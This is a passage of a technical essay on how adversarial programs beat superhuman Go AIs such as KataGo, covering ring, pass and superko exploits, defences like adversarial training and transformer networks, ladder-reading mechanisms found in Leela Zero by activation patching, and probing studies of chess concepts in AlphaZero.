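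Ju and colleagues also published maps of the hybrid's attention, the weights with which it relates one point to others. One map, for a single point in a game with a cyclic group, shows attention only on the white stones that survive to the end. This is a selected example without any intervention, so it is weak evidence about how the hybrid reaches its judgement. The convolutional network's failure is more informative. That network learned from human games without self-play and makes the same error, so self-play can't be the only cause. Large rings hardly ever occur in either kind of training.

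These results are consistent with KataGo having learned only an approximation of the concept, but they don't rule out that it represents the concept correctly and either doesn't use it or gives other factors more weight. Ownership predictions are outputs, so they would be wrong in any of these cases. Probes fitted at each layer on ordinary groups and tested on doomed cyclic groups could distinguish between them.

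The adversary's training history suggests that the faulty rule isn't limited to rings. Partway through training, before it settled on cyclic groups, the adversary was already beating KataGo with search turned off by capturing large groups that had run short of liberties. Most of those groups were not rings. Wang and colleagues' expert found that the victim could usually save its stones until just before the capture, and these attacks almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo thus seems to misjudge large groups more generally, and rings may be the case in which the error is large enough, and lasts for enough moves, that a deep search doesn't correct it.

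Wu has since described the problem in similar terms in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the later attacks. He pointed out that fights around cyclic groups vary as much as ordinary capturing races do. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. It may be racing against a group outside, making eyes of its own, or both. Self-play explores ordinary races thoroughly, but too little of what the network learns there carries over to rings. He therefore expects the network to have many separate flaws, and any one adversary to find only one or two of them. If he is right, a network can learn to handle the rings in its training set and still misjudge other kinds.

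## KataGo's defences as tests of the diagnosis

People have tried to protect KataGo from exploits in several ways, and each attempt is also a rough test of what causes the weakness. If KataGo misjudges large rings because it rarely trained on them, training on games that contain them should improve its judgement. If the cause is convolution, a network built without convolutions should do better. Developers seldom wrote down such predictions in advance, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be in a planned experiment. For most of the defences, though, researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which is a demanding test.

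### The rule against premature passing

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the computer-Go scoring rules that KataGo was using. Under these rules, the game ends when both players pass, and nobody removes dead stones before the count. The adversary held one corner that contained no enemy stones and left some of its own doomed stones in KataGo's much larger area. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too. The adversary then scored its corner, but KataGo got nothing for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It had trained for only 20.4 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day of computing on an Nvidia V100 processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

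Wang and colleagues responded by hard-coding a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed on every turn, and an ordinary algorithm can check this. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. KataGo with the rule was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version when neither used search.

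The rule doesn't change the network, so its success doesn't show why the network favoured passing. It stops every version of the trick because the mistake is always the same kind of move, and an algorithm can work out when that move is safe. The rule shouldn't help against an exploit that doesn't depend on passing, and it didn't help against the cyclic adversary. With the rule switched on, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to that adversary without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. A similar rule for rings would be much harder to write because it would have to tell live large rings from dead ones, which is the judgement KataGo gets wrong.

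### Training on cyclic positions

Wu began training KataGo on cyclic positions in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions he had written by hand, in which the exploit was already under way. Go players online kept finding other kinds of rings, and Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

If scarce data is the cause, this training should weaken the exploit. The protection would extend to rings unlike those in the training set if KataGo learned a better general rule for judging groups, but not if it learned separate corrections for particular kinds of ring.

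The training worked against the original adversary, which had won every game against the undefended network without search. Against a network from May 2023, after five months of training on cyclic positions, it won only about 6%, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. It won none of 50 games when KataGo had 32 visits. Since at least 2021, Wu had also been starting some self-play games from other rare positions, but those had not prevented the exploit. Training on cyclic positions specifically, rather than on unusual positions in general, therefore seems to have made KataGo more resistant to this adversary.

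Further training against the defended networks restored the adversary's success. Wang and colleagues attacked the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later ones:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Retrained for this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained for this network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
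| December 2023 | Retrained for this network | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained for this network | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained for the December 2023 network | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained for this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained for this network | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also report a 92% win rate against the December 2023 network but don't give the number of visits. KataGo was probably searching very little in those games, since the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more.

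Between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, Wu added positions from the latest attack to KataGo's training. That attack almost stopped working, but a different one replaced it. Each new adversary still captured a ring, but in 2023 the ring moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The adversary for the December network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, with two crossing cuts between the players' stones. The one for the May network made the ring larger and more oblong.

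The large-ring attack also works on the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained for that network. The weakness to large rings was therefore already present when Wu repaired the previous weakness, as one would expect if KataGo has many separate flaws and any one adversary finds only a few of them.

Some of these attacks were harder to find or carry out than others. The large-ring adversary took 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with 1,098 for its predecessor, although both started from an adversary that had already taken more than 3,000 GPU-days to train. Pelrine, the team's expert, needed over 20 attempts to reproduce the December attack by hand against KataGo with 512 visits. He beat the same network with a large ring on his third attempt, when it had 4,096 visits, according to *Positional adversarial training*, another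 page on the website.

The results fit the diagnosis that KataGo approximates the concept of a capturable group. Training on rare cases improved the approximation for similar positions but left it wrong for less similar ones. But a network that had memorised certain ring shapes would have much the same win rates, and only examining its activations could distinguish the two explanations.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

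Hand-written positions cover only the rings that people have thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training. They began with the June 2022 network, which had never trained on cyclic positions. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general strength.

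KataGo quickly learned to resist any fixed adversary. With 256 visits, it won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against, and it still beat the earlier ones. Over all nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. The final network was slightly weaker in general play, losing 66% of its games against the June 2022 network when both had 4,096 visits, but it was still clearly superhuman.

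The last adversary nevertheless beat the final KataGo in 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and in 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against more than 512. Like all the other adversaries, it captured a ring of stones.

The adversary's group inside the ring changed most from round to round. In the first round, the adversary made a small living group there and got KataGo to give the ring an eye. In the second, it made the inner group very large. Around the middle of the series, it first claimed territory of its own, then let KataGo invade and cut off a small group at the edge, which became the group inside the ring. The last adversary used a small diamond of stones.

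Despite these differences, Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knew how to beat one of the attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The usual answer is to capture the inner group before the adversary captures the ring, which is easy because the inner group has few liberties. The researchers conclude, again from wins and losses alone, that KataGo's learned representations do not generalise smoothly between the variants.

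KataGo's learning carried over to some extent to an adversary it had not trained against. Its first four rounds of training made it progressively better at resisting the adversary built for the December 2023 network, and that adversary won only 5% of games against the final network. By contrast, the adversary from the ninth round won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. Nine rounds of varied attacks thus gave broader protection than a year of hand-written positions, but the comparison is confounded because the two networks differ in architecture and in the share of training games that involved rings.

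Two further adversaries attacked the final network without access to any of the intermediate versions. One won 81% of games and the other 91% when KataGo had 512 visits, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%. The first adversary used a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and it is normally a safe connection because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can play at the other. The adversary waited until a ring containing several of these joints was almost out of liberties and then threatened to split one. KataGo could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones, but it made the natural reply, which filled the ring's own second-last liberty and let the adversary capture the whole ring.

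Nine rounds are too few to rule out scarce data as the cause. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversary failed to learn an attack that worked well once KataGo had 16 visits, so KataGo had little to learn from in the next defence. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. They thought that much more adversarial training of KataGo might eventually make it impractical to exploit, but nobody has shown how much more it would take.

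### Replacing the convolutions

Wu hypothesises that the vulnerability arises because convolutional layers pass a count from stone to stone, and in a closed ring the count returns to where it started. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and within a single layer each patch can use information from any other patch, not just its neighbours. If the vulnerability depends on convolution, a strong Go program built on a vision transformer should resist the attack.

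Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and put 16 transformer layers between them. They trained the network from scratch by self-play, without any of Wu's special starting positions. They estimate that with 65,536 visits it plays slightly better than the best human ever has. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the website's page on this experiment, describes the games move by move.

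The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without retraining. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also did very well against a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained by the same method for comparison, so its attack was not specific to transformers.

Two positions that differ by one stone show that the ring itself matters here too. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that Black is winning and that contains a large ring. With 512 visits, the transformer's estimate of White's winning chance averaged 79.9%. When they swapped one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the figure fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer's estimate for the closed ring was 6.5%, which is almost correct.

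The retrained adversary could beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, much as the original adversary could beat KataGo on 12-by-12 boards. This counts against the objection that 16 layers are too few to analyse a shape that spans a full board. If that were the problem, the transformer should be noticeably safer on small boards. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

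The experiment refutes the strong form of Wu's hypothesis, that convolution is necessary for the error. It does not rule out a weaker form, because Wu also argued that training gives a network little reason to learn a better rule. A transformer can relate distant stones directly, but without much reason to do so, it may also learn to pass counts between neighbours. The weaker form is therefore consistent with either result. The convolutional comparison network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which hints that architecture matters a little.

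A more informative experiment would train a transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength on the same set of cyclic positions, then attack both with new kinds of ring. If convolution makes the right rule harder to learn, the transformer should generalise better to the new rings.

ResTNet, the hybrid network that Ju and colleagues built, comes closest to such a comparison, though it was trained on ordinary human games. It lost to the original adversary about a third as often as the purely convolutional network did. Each network played 720 games, 30 from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The games therefore tested whether ResTNet could find the right defence, but not whether it would avoid forming a ring.

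The gap between the two networks is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on each loss rate is just over three percentage points. The hybrid's greater general strength may explain some of the gap, but its advantage was modest. It won 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Depth may also matter, because the convolutional network had only ten blocks, enough to carry information a distance of about 20 points. On a large ring, some of the necessary information may not have arrived before the last block. KataGo's 40-block network was deep enough to avoid this problem, so transformer blocks might help it less.

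More importantly, nobody has trained an adversary against ResTNet. After five months of training on cyclic positions, KataGo also did well against the original adversary, but it then lost 47% of games to the retrained one. Ju and colleagues' result shows that the hybrid resists one known attack better than a similar convolutional network, but it doesn't show how well it would resist an attack designed for it.

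### The gift attack

One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network found an attack unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the network is already superhuman.

The attack depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a single stone inside an effectively dead enemy group, and it needlessly adds a second. The adversary captures both. KataGo could normally recapture one stone, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary then completes a second eye on its next turn, which makes the group permanently safe.

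In a game described on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when capturing them would not yet have saved the adversary's group. It made the same kind of offer at move 344, but the position had changed, and a large adversary group came back to life. KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

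The fault seems to differ from the one behind the cyclic exploit. KataGo's inputs specify the rules of the game and mark any moves that superko currently forbids. But when Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions did not change. Of the four faults, this looks most like an unused concept. However, no one has probed the intermediate layers, so it is also possible that the network never encodes what the rule implies for the position.

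Wu suggests that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in well over 99% of positions, and in ordinary games the same shape is usually harmless. This may explain why KataGo fails to account for the danger, but not why it offers the stones, because offering them would gain it nothing even without the rule.

Search helps KataGo more against the gift attack than it does with rings. The adversary punishes KataGo's mistake within two or three moves, so KataGo can often see this by looking slightly further ahead. The adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack when KataGo used one visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512.

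The December 2023 network was still vulnerable to gifts after a year of training on rings. Wu then added positions from these games to the training data, and the known gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. But KataGo had similar success against the original cyclic adversary, and nobody has reported training a new gift adversary to see whether the repair holds.

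### Self-play and the supply of rare positions

Since convolution is not a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely explanation for the cyclic vulnerability. A program trained by self-play faces only opponents that match its strength and evaluate positions the same way, so its errors could persist. If both copies of KataGo evaluate a doomed ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, the ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the error.

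The explanation accounts for the similar weakness in other Go programs, most of which learned in much the same way. It also suggests a remedy, training against a population of opponents with different styles. Researchers have used similar methods for other games, but no one seems to have tested whether they remove the cyclic vulnerability from a strong Go program.

However, self-play can't be the whole cause, since a network trained on human games makes the same error. In the iterated training, almost a fifth of KataGo's games were against an opponent that attacked rings, yet KataGo remained vulnerable to new variants of the attack. Like self-play, both kinds of training gave the network a narrow set of examples. Strong human players seldom build large rings, and each adversary in the iterated training attacked them in roughly one way. Scarce and repetitive data is therefore the better-supported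 explanation, and self-play is one common way a network ends up with such data.

Since these experiments, KataGo's developers have released larger convolutional networks, beginning in May 2024. In 2026 they added support for transformers, which they describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. No one seems to have published results from training an adversary against either kind. Greater strength alone is no reason to expect immunity, since both the transformer and the convolutional comparison network in Tseng and colleagues' experiment became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. Researchers could use KataGo's new transformers to compare the two architectures at a much higher level of play, provided that both kinds of network train on the same cyclic positions and face adversaries trained with equal resources.

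## Ladders in Go: a calculation supplied by hand

Training on rare positions gave KataGo only uneven protection against rings. For ladders, an older weakness of Go programs, Wu instead used an ordinary algorithm to work out the outcome and pass it to the network as an input. Researchers also know more about what happens inside a network that reads ladders, because one study changed a network's activations and measured the effect on its choice of move.

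### One reply at a time

A ladder captures stones by repeatedly threatening them, leaving them a single liberty each time. This example uses a 19-by-19 board with columns and rows numbered from the lower left corner. White has a stone at (4,4), Black has stones at (3,4), (4,3) and (5,3), and it is Black's turn.

| Move | Stone played | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black at (4,5) | (5,4) |
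| 2 | White at (5,4) | (5,5) and (6,4) |
| 3 | Black at (6,4) | (5,5) |
| 4 | White at (5,5) | (5,6) and (6,5) |
| 5 | Black at (5,6) | (6,5) |
| 6 | White at (6,5) | (6,6) and (7,5) |

After move 4, White's newest stone is in the same situation as the first one, one point further along the diagonal. White has to extend every time or lose the stones at once, and Black has to take the liberty that blocks White's path. If Black instead played at (5,5) on move 3, White would reply at (6,4) and have three liberties, enough to get away. On an otherwise empty board, the ladder runs to the opposite corner, where White has no room left, and Black captures 30 stones on move 59.

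An extra white stone at (17,17) makes no difference for the first 49 moves. On move 50, White plays at (17,16), which connects the stones Black is chasing to the extra one and gives the group three liberties. White escapes, and Black has used 25 moves to place scattered stones that White can now attack. Go players call an extra stone like this a ladder breaker.

Both players need to know the result before the ladder starts, since White shouldn't run without a breaker and Black shouldn't chase if there is one. Good players work this out in their heads and avoid the losing side, so long ladders rarely appear on the board.

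### Why programs misread ladders

Learning which distant stones matter is a bigger obstacle for the network than the distance to the breaker. The stone at (17,17) is 13 points from the start of the ladder, and a convolutional network that carries information two points per block can cover that in seven blocks. But a white stone on the ladder's path reverses the result, while one well to the side usually has no effect. In principle, the layers could pass a mark from the breaker back along the diagonal, one point at a time. They would have to learn this separately for each of the four diagonal directions, because the architecture has no built-in rotational symmetry.

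Search should help, since a ladder has few sensible moves, but a search that divides its visits among several moves may not follow one line far enough. Facebook AI (2019) explains that even if each correct move has a high probability, a program is unlikely to choose all of them in a long sequence. If a program picked the right move 95% of the time, independently at each step, it would follow the 59-move ladder to its end in about 5% of attempts. This is only an illustration, because real searches don't choose moves independently.

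ELF OpenGo is Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning games through self-play. It beat four leading professionals 20–0, but Tian, Ma and colleagues found in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) that it never fully mastered ladders. They took 100 games containing ladders from an online server where an early version of the program had played, extracted the decisive position from each, and added every rotation and reflection. They then measured how often the network made a ladder mistake at different stages of training.

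The error rate generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, stayed fixed, but it rose after each cut in the learning rate before recovering. The program still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move reduced but did not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues' survey of known weaknesses also describes many Go programs misjudging ladders even with thousands of visits, especially early in the game.

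Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations. On this view, each additional length of ladder probably needs more training, which would make the ladder an approximated concept. But their evidence comes from the program's moves, and they did not examine its activations.

### How Leela Zero detects a breaker

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the mechanism Leela Zero uses to read ladders. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. Its only inputs are the stone positions over the last eight time steps and whose turn it is. Du chose it over KataGo because KataGo receives the ladder's outcome as an input, which leaves little to explain about how it reads ladders.

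The study used 50 minimal pairs. Both boards in a pair contained the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one had a breaker. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied between pairs. Du ran the network without search and recorded the probability it gave to continuing the ladder. The average log probability was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The network could therefore judge these simple ladders fairly well.

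Du then copied activations from the run with the breaker into the run without it. The effect of a patch is

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker)).

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network treated the ladder as though the breaker were there. When Du patched each channel at every layer, 104 of the 256 channels had an effect of less than 1%. Much of the network therefore seemed to have little to do with ladders, but too many channels remained for a complete account.

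Du used path patching to find where the important information enters. Each block in Leela Zero adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input, so an early block can influence the move directly or through any combination of later blocks. A network with three blocks has eight such routes. Ordinary activation patching changes every route through the chosen component, while path patching changes only one. Leela Zero sets negative values to zero after each addition, so Du first rewrote the network in an equivalent form whose output is a sum over routes.

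Layers before the tenth had almost no direct effect on the move. But when Du measured the importance of information passed between pairs of layers, the first five or so layers stood out as important. They seemed to prepare something the later layers used.

Most of it was in channel 118. Patching that channel in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most influential channel. Applied to the averages above, an effect of 79.9% would reduce the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The patch replaces only 1,805 numbers, one for each point of the board in each of the five layers.

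This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for the two channels that stand out when KataGo evaluates rings, because Du changed the channel and the network's choice of move changed with it. However, the percentages for separate patches need not add up to 100%, because some late layers have the opposite effect. Du also patched only from the board with a breaker to the board without one. The results therefore show that channel 118 can carry most of the breaker's effect, but not how much of the correct judgement would survive without that channel.

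The judgement forms very early. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder, and channel 118 differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4. Du concludes that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics and does not play the ladder out internally. A few channels seemed to be playing it out when Du plotted their activations, but they did not affect the move.

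Channel 118 does not recognise ladders, either. When Du moved a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. It seems to detect a ladder breaker whether or not there is a ladder, so some other part of the network must recognise the ladder.

How the network computes channel 118 remains mostly unexplained. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that contribute to it, but together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, about two-fifths of what patching the channel itself achieved. The main analysis covers just one of the four diagonal directions. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on the project, found what appear to be similar early channels for the other three.

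The study explains how Leela Zero gets ladders right, but it leaves out many positions that the network gets wrong. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders. Du thinks this is probably because players almost never play ladders out, so long ones are rare in the training games. This fits Tian and colleagues' suspicion that programs learn ladders case by case.

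The excluded ladders would be a good test of the mechanism. If channel 118 fails to register the breaker on them, the network has only an approximation of the concept. If the channel is correct but the move is still wrong, the error comes from how later layers recognise the ladder or use the information. Ladders with distant breakers would be another test. By the end of the fifth block, information has travelled at most about 11 points, so in the earlier example, channel 118's value at the start of the ladder cannot yet depend on the breaker at (17,17). Leela Zero should either misjudge such ladders more often or rely on later layers for them.

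Du suggested studying older versions of Leela Zero that could not yet read ladders, and applying the same methods to the cyclic exploit. Ju and colleagues later probed their two ten-block networks for ladder outcomes and scored 59.15% on the convolutional network and 80.01% on the hybrid, but did not look for a counterpart to channel 118.

### KataGo's ladder input

Before KataGo's network evaluates a position, an ordinary algorithm checks for ladders and marks the results on four of the 18 input maps that Wu describes, so the network doesn't have to calculate them itself. Three of these maps show which stones a player can capture in a ladder, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth shows which moves would catch enemy stones in a ladder.

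Exact calculation is practical because a ladder has only one or two candidate moves at each step, so the algorithm can follow dozens of moves with little computation. KataGo's network receives these maps for each position it evaluates, so the search can get the outcome at the start of a ladder without following it across the board.

According to Wang and colleagues, this solved the problem in KataGo. Wu's experiments don't isolate how much the ladder maps contribute. He trained a version without any of the specialised Go inputs, which include liberties and permanently safe areas as well as ladders. That version also lacked two small rules about the end of the game. After about two days, it was rated 1168 Elo and the full version 1329, so the full version should win about 72% of games between them. The full version reached the weaker one's rating with roughly two-thirds of the training.

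We can infer little from the remedy's success about what was wrong with earlier networks, because supplying the correct answer helps whether a network has no concept of a ladder, has an unreliable one, or fails to use a good one. It also removes the need for the network to learn to read ladders itself. If someone blanked out the four maps, KataGo might well be worse at ladders than Leela Zero, which had to learn them from the stones.

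For the same reason, the repair doesn't extend to other long sequences. Wang and colleagues built a position, unlike any in a real game, in which Black has several separate columns of stones. Black wins by connecting two columns whenever White plays between them, and by connecting any other pair when White plays elsewhere. The joined columns surround a large white group. The plan is simple for a person, but when KataGo played itself from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues think KataGo struggles because Black must follow the plan for many moves without a mistake. KataGo's ladder maps don't help because the position isn't a ladder.

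KataGo's liberty maps are also exact, and they help with a simpler mistake. Other programs sometimes fail to notice that a player can capture a very large group on the next move, and Wang and colleagues report that the liberty maps reduce this problem. They do not protect KataGo from the cyclic exploit, because they give only one of the facts needed to decide whether a capture will work, while the ladder maps give the answer itself. The network still has to combine the liberty counts with the eyes and liberties of the surrounding groups. Computing exactly whether a ring can be captured would be harder than reading a ladder, because the fights around a ring branch far more.

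### Repairs without an exact algorithm

For some other known weaknesses, no short calculation gives the answer. One is the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening associated with the professional player Mi Yuting. A player who misses certain unusual moves in this opening falls behind. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), described some of its variations as outright blind spots for programs trained without help.

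Self-play can preserve such a blind spot. Suppose the policy gives the key move a probability of 0.0001. After 1,000 visits to the position, the second term in KataGo's search formula is only about 0.003 for that move, compared with about 0.035 for a move with a probability of 0.3 that the search has already tried 300 times. Unless the key move starts with a high estimated value, the search may never try it, and then the policy gets no evidence that it is good.

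KataGo's developers therefore added positions from human games and other outside sources, as KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* explains. These made up 5% to 10% of the training material, either as starting positions for self-play or as "hint" positions, where the search had to look more deeply at a surprising move that might be good. KataGo still learned from its own games, but those games now reached positions it would rarely have found alone. The developers hoped that the new networks understood the Flying Dagger much better, but warned that the networks might still understand it imperfectly. The networks were possibly a little weaker in ordinary self-play, perhaps because they had more kinds of position to learn. These experiments with outside data took place in the last 40 days of a run that ended in June 2020, and KataGo's training history describes their results as mixed.

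Wu used the same approach on a narrower target, problem 120 in the classical collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which modern Go programs had all failed to solve. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of extra training on 28 GPUs, in which about 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. Even this much training does not guarantee a reliable answer. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), attempts to analyse such problems with programs of this type have not produced definitive results.

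## Chess engines: known concepts and an undervalued checkmate

Programmers of conventional chess engines have spent decades turning ideas such as king safety and piece mobility into formulas. Researchers can use these formulas to compute many human concepts for any position, then check whether a neural network's activations contain them. As a result, they know more about the concepts in chess networks than about those in KataGo. But the work on chess has produced no family of exploits like the ring attacks on KataGo, so they know less about how chess networks fail.

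The squares of a chessboard are labelled by column from a to h and by row from 1 to 8. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no reply can stop. In chess notation, Qxh7+ means the queen captures a piece on h7 and attacks the king, and fxg7+ means a pawn from the f column does the same on g7.

### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play. Its network has 20 residual blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square. Like KataGo's network, it has policy and value outputs that guide a search.

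In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted linear probes to every block of the network at many points during a million training steps. They took most of their more complex concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted the probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They used the same positions throughout, so a change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

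For a concept with a numerical value *c*, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's prediction, c̄ is the average value, and the sums run over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing also scores 0. They compared the results with probes on the raw board, on the untrained network and on random labels.

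One concept was Stockfish's total score for a position. The probes could barely read it during the first 16,000 training steps, but from 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after the tenth block. Another concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for this concept rose through the whole depth of the network, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the opponent's moves without search.

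The probes did poorly on other concepts. They never predicted well how many pawns were on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop, which matters because such pawns block the bishop. For a few concepts, the score stayed near zero at every layer and every stage of training. A disproportionate number of the low-scoring concepts involved pawns.

The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), compares the order in which concepts appeared with the weaknesses of early versions of the network. The researchers predicted AlphaZero's value output from a few of Stockfish's concepts and tracked each concept's weight during training. Material, the worth of the pieces on the board, mattered early. King safety and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps.

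Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between successive versions before he had seen these results. He found that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude concept of material. It lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000, which underestimated attacks on its own king and lost 79 games and won one against the version at 64,000. Kramnik's account fits the order in which the weights grew. But he also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every respect, so the second match doesn't show that a poor concept of king safety caused the losses.

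### Why a poor score need not mean a blind spot

The low scores for pawns may come from the probes. With 16,384 activations to choose from, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that favours probes with few non-zero weights. This penalty makes it harder for a probe to capture concepts that the network spreads over many squares, which may include pawn concepts because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

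They illustrate the problem with an imaginary channel that is positive on the enemy queen's square whenever the queen can be captured and zero everywhere else. The channel represents the concept perfectly, but a probe needs a weight for every square to read it. Under the penalty, the probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are captured most often and miss captures on the rest.

Probe results also depend on the choice of layer. In the trained network, the probes predicted Stockfish's measures of threats and of imbalance between the two sides' pieces best from early blocks and much less accurately from later ones. The later blocks may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Someone who probed only the last block might have concluded that AlphaZero had never computed these concepts.

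A low score can also mean that the network represents the concept differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's formula for threats combines which threats exist with how much each is worth. A network could detect every threat but value them differently, and the probe would still score badly. The probes did much better on specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

The errors for the total score show the same effect. Among the positions with the largest errors, McGrath and colleagues found 12 in which the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, usually as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from taking the capture into account. In these positions the probe had probably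 picked up something useful that the formula leaves out.

To call the bishop's pawn count a blind spot, researchers would have to show that AlphaZero chooses worse moves when that count matters. With KataGo, they already had games it had lost before they looked for the concept. Low probe scores can at best suggest where to look for an exploit.

### Concepts that the engine has and people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) reversed the search for missing concepts by looking for ones that AlphaZero uses and human experts don't.

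They had no labels for such concepts, so they started from AlphaZero's search. For each position, the search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several inferior ones. Let z⁺ be a layer's activations at some point in the preferred sequence and z⁻ the activations at the same point in an inferior one. The researchers looked for the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step. If AlphaZero prefers the first sequence because of a concept, *v* should point in that concept's direction.

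This procedure yields many vectors, including some that apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions for a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if this training worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The second filter kept concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

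Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried a second set based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of the 52 puzzles in the first set and 24 of the 51 in the second. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Separate evidence that the vectors affect play comes from an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which tested vectors for known strategic themes. Shifting AlphaZero's activations along a theme's vector made it solve more puzzles on that theme, and the vectors that had done best on held-out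 positions helped most.

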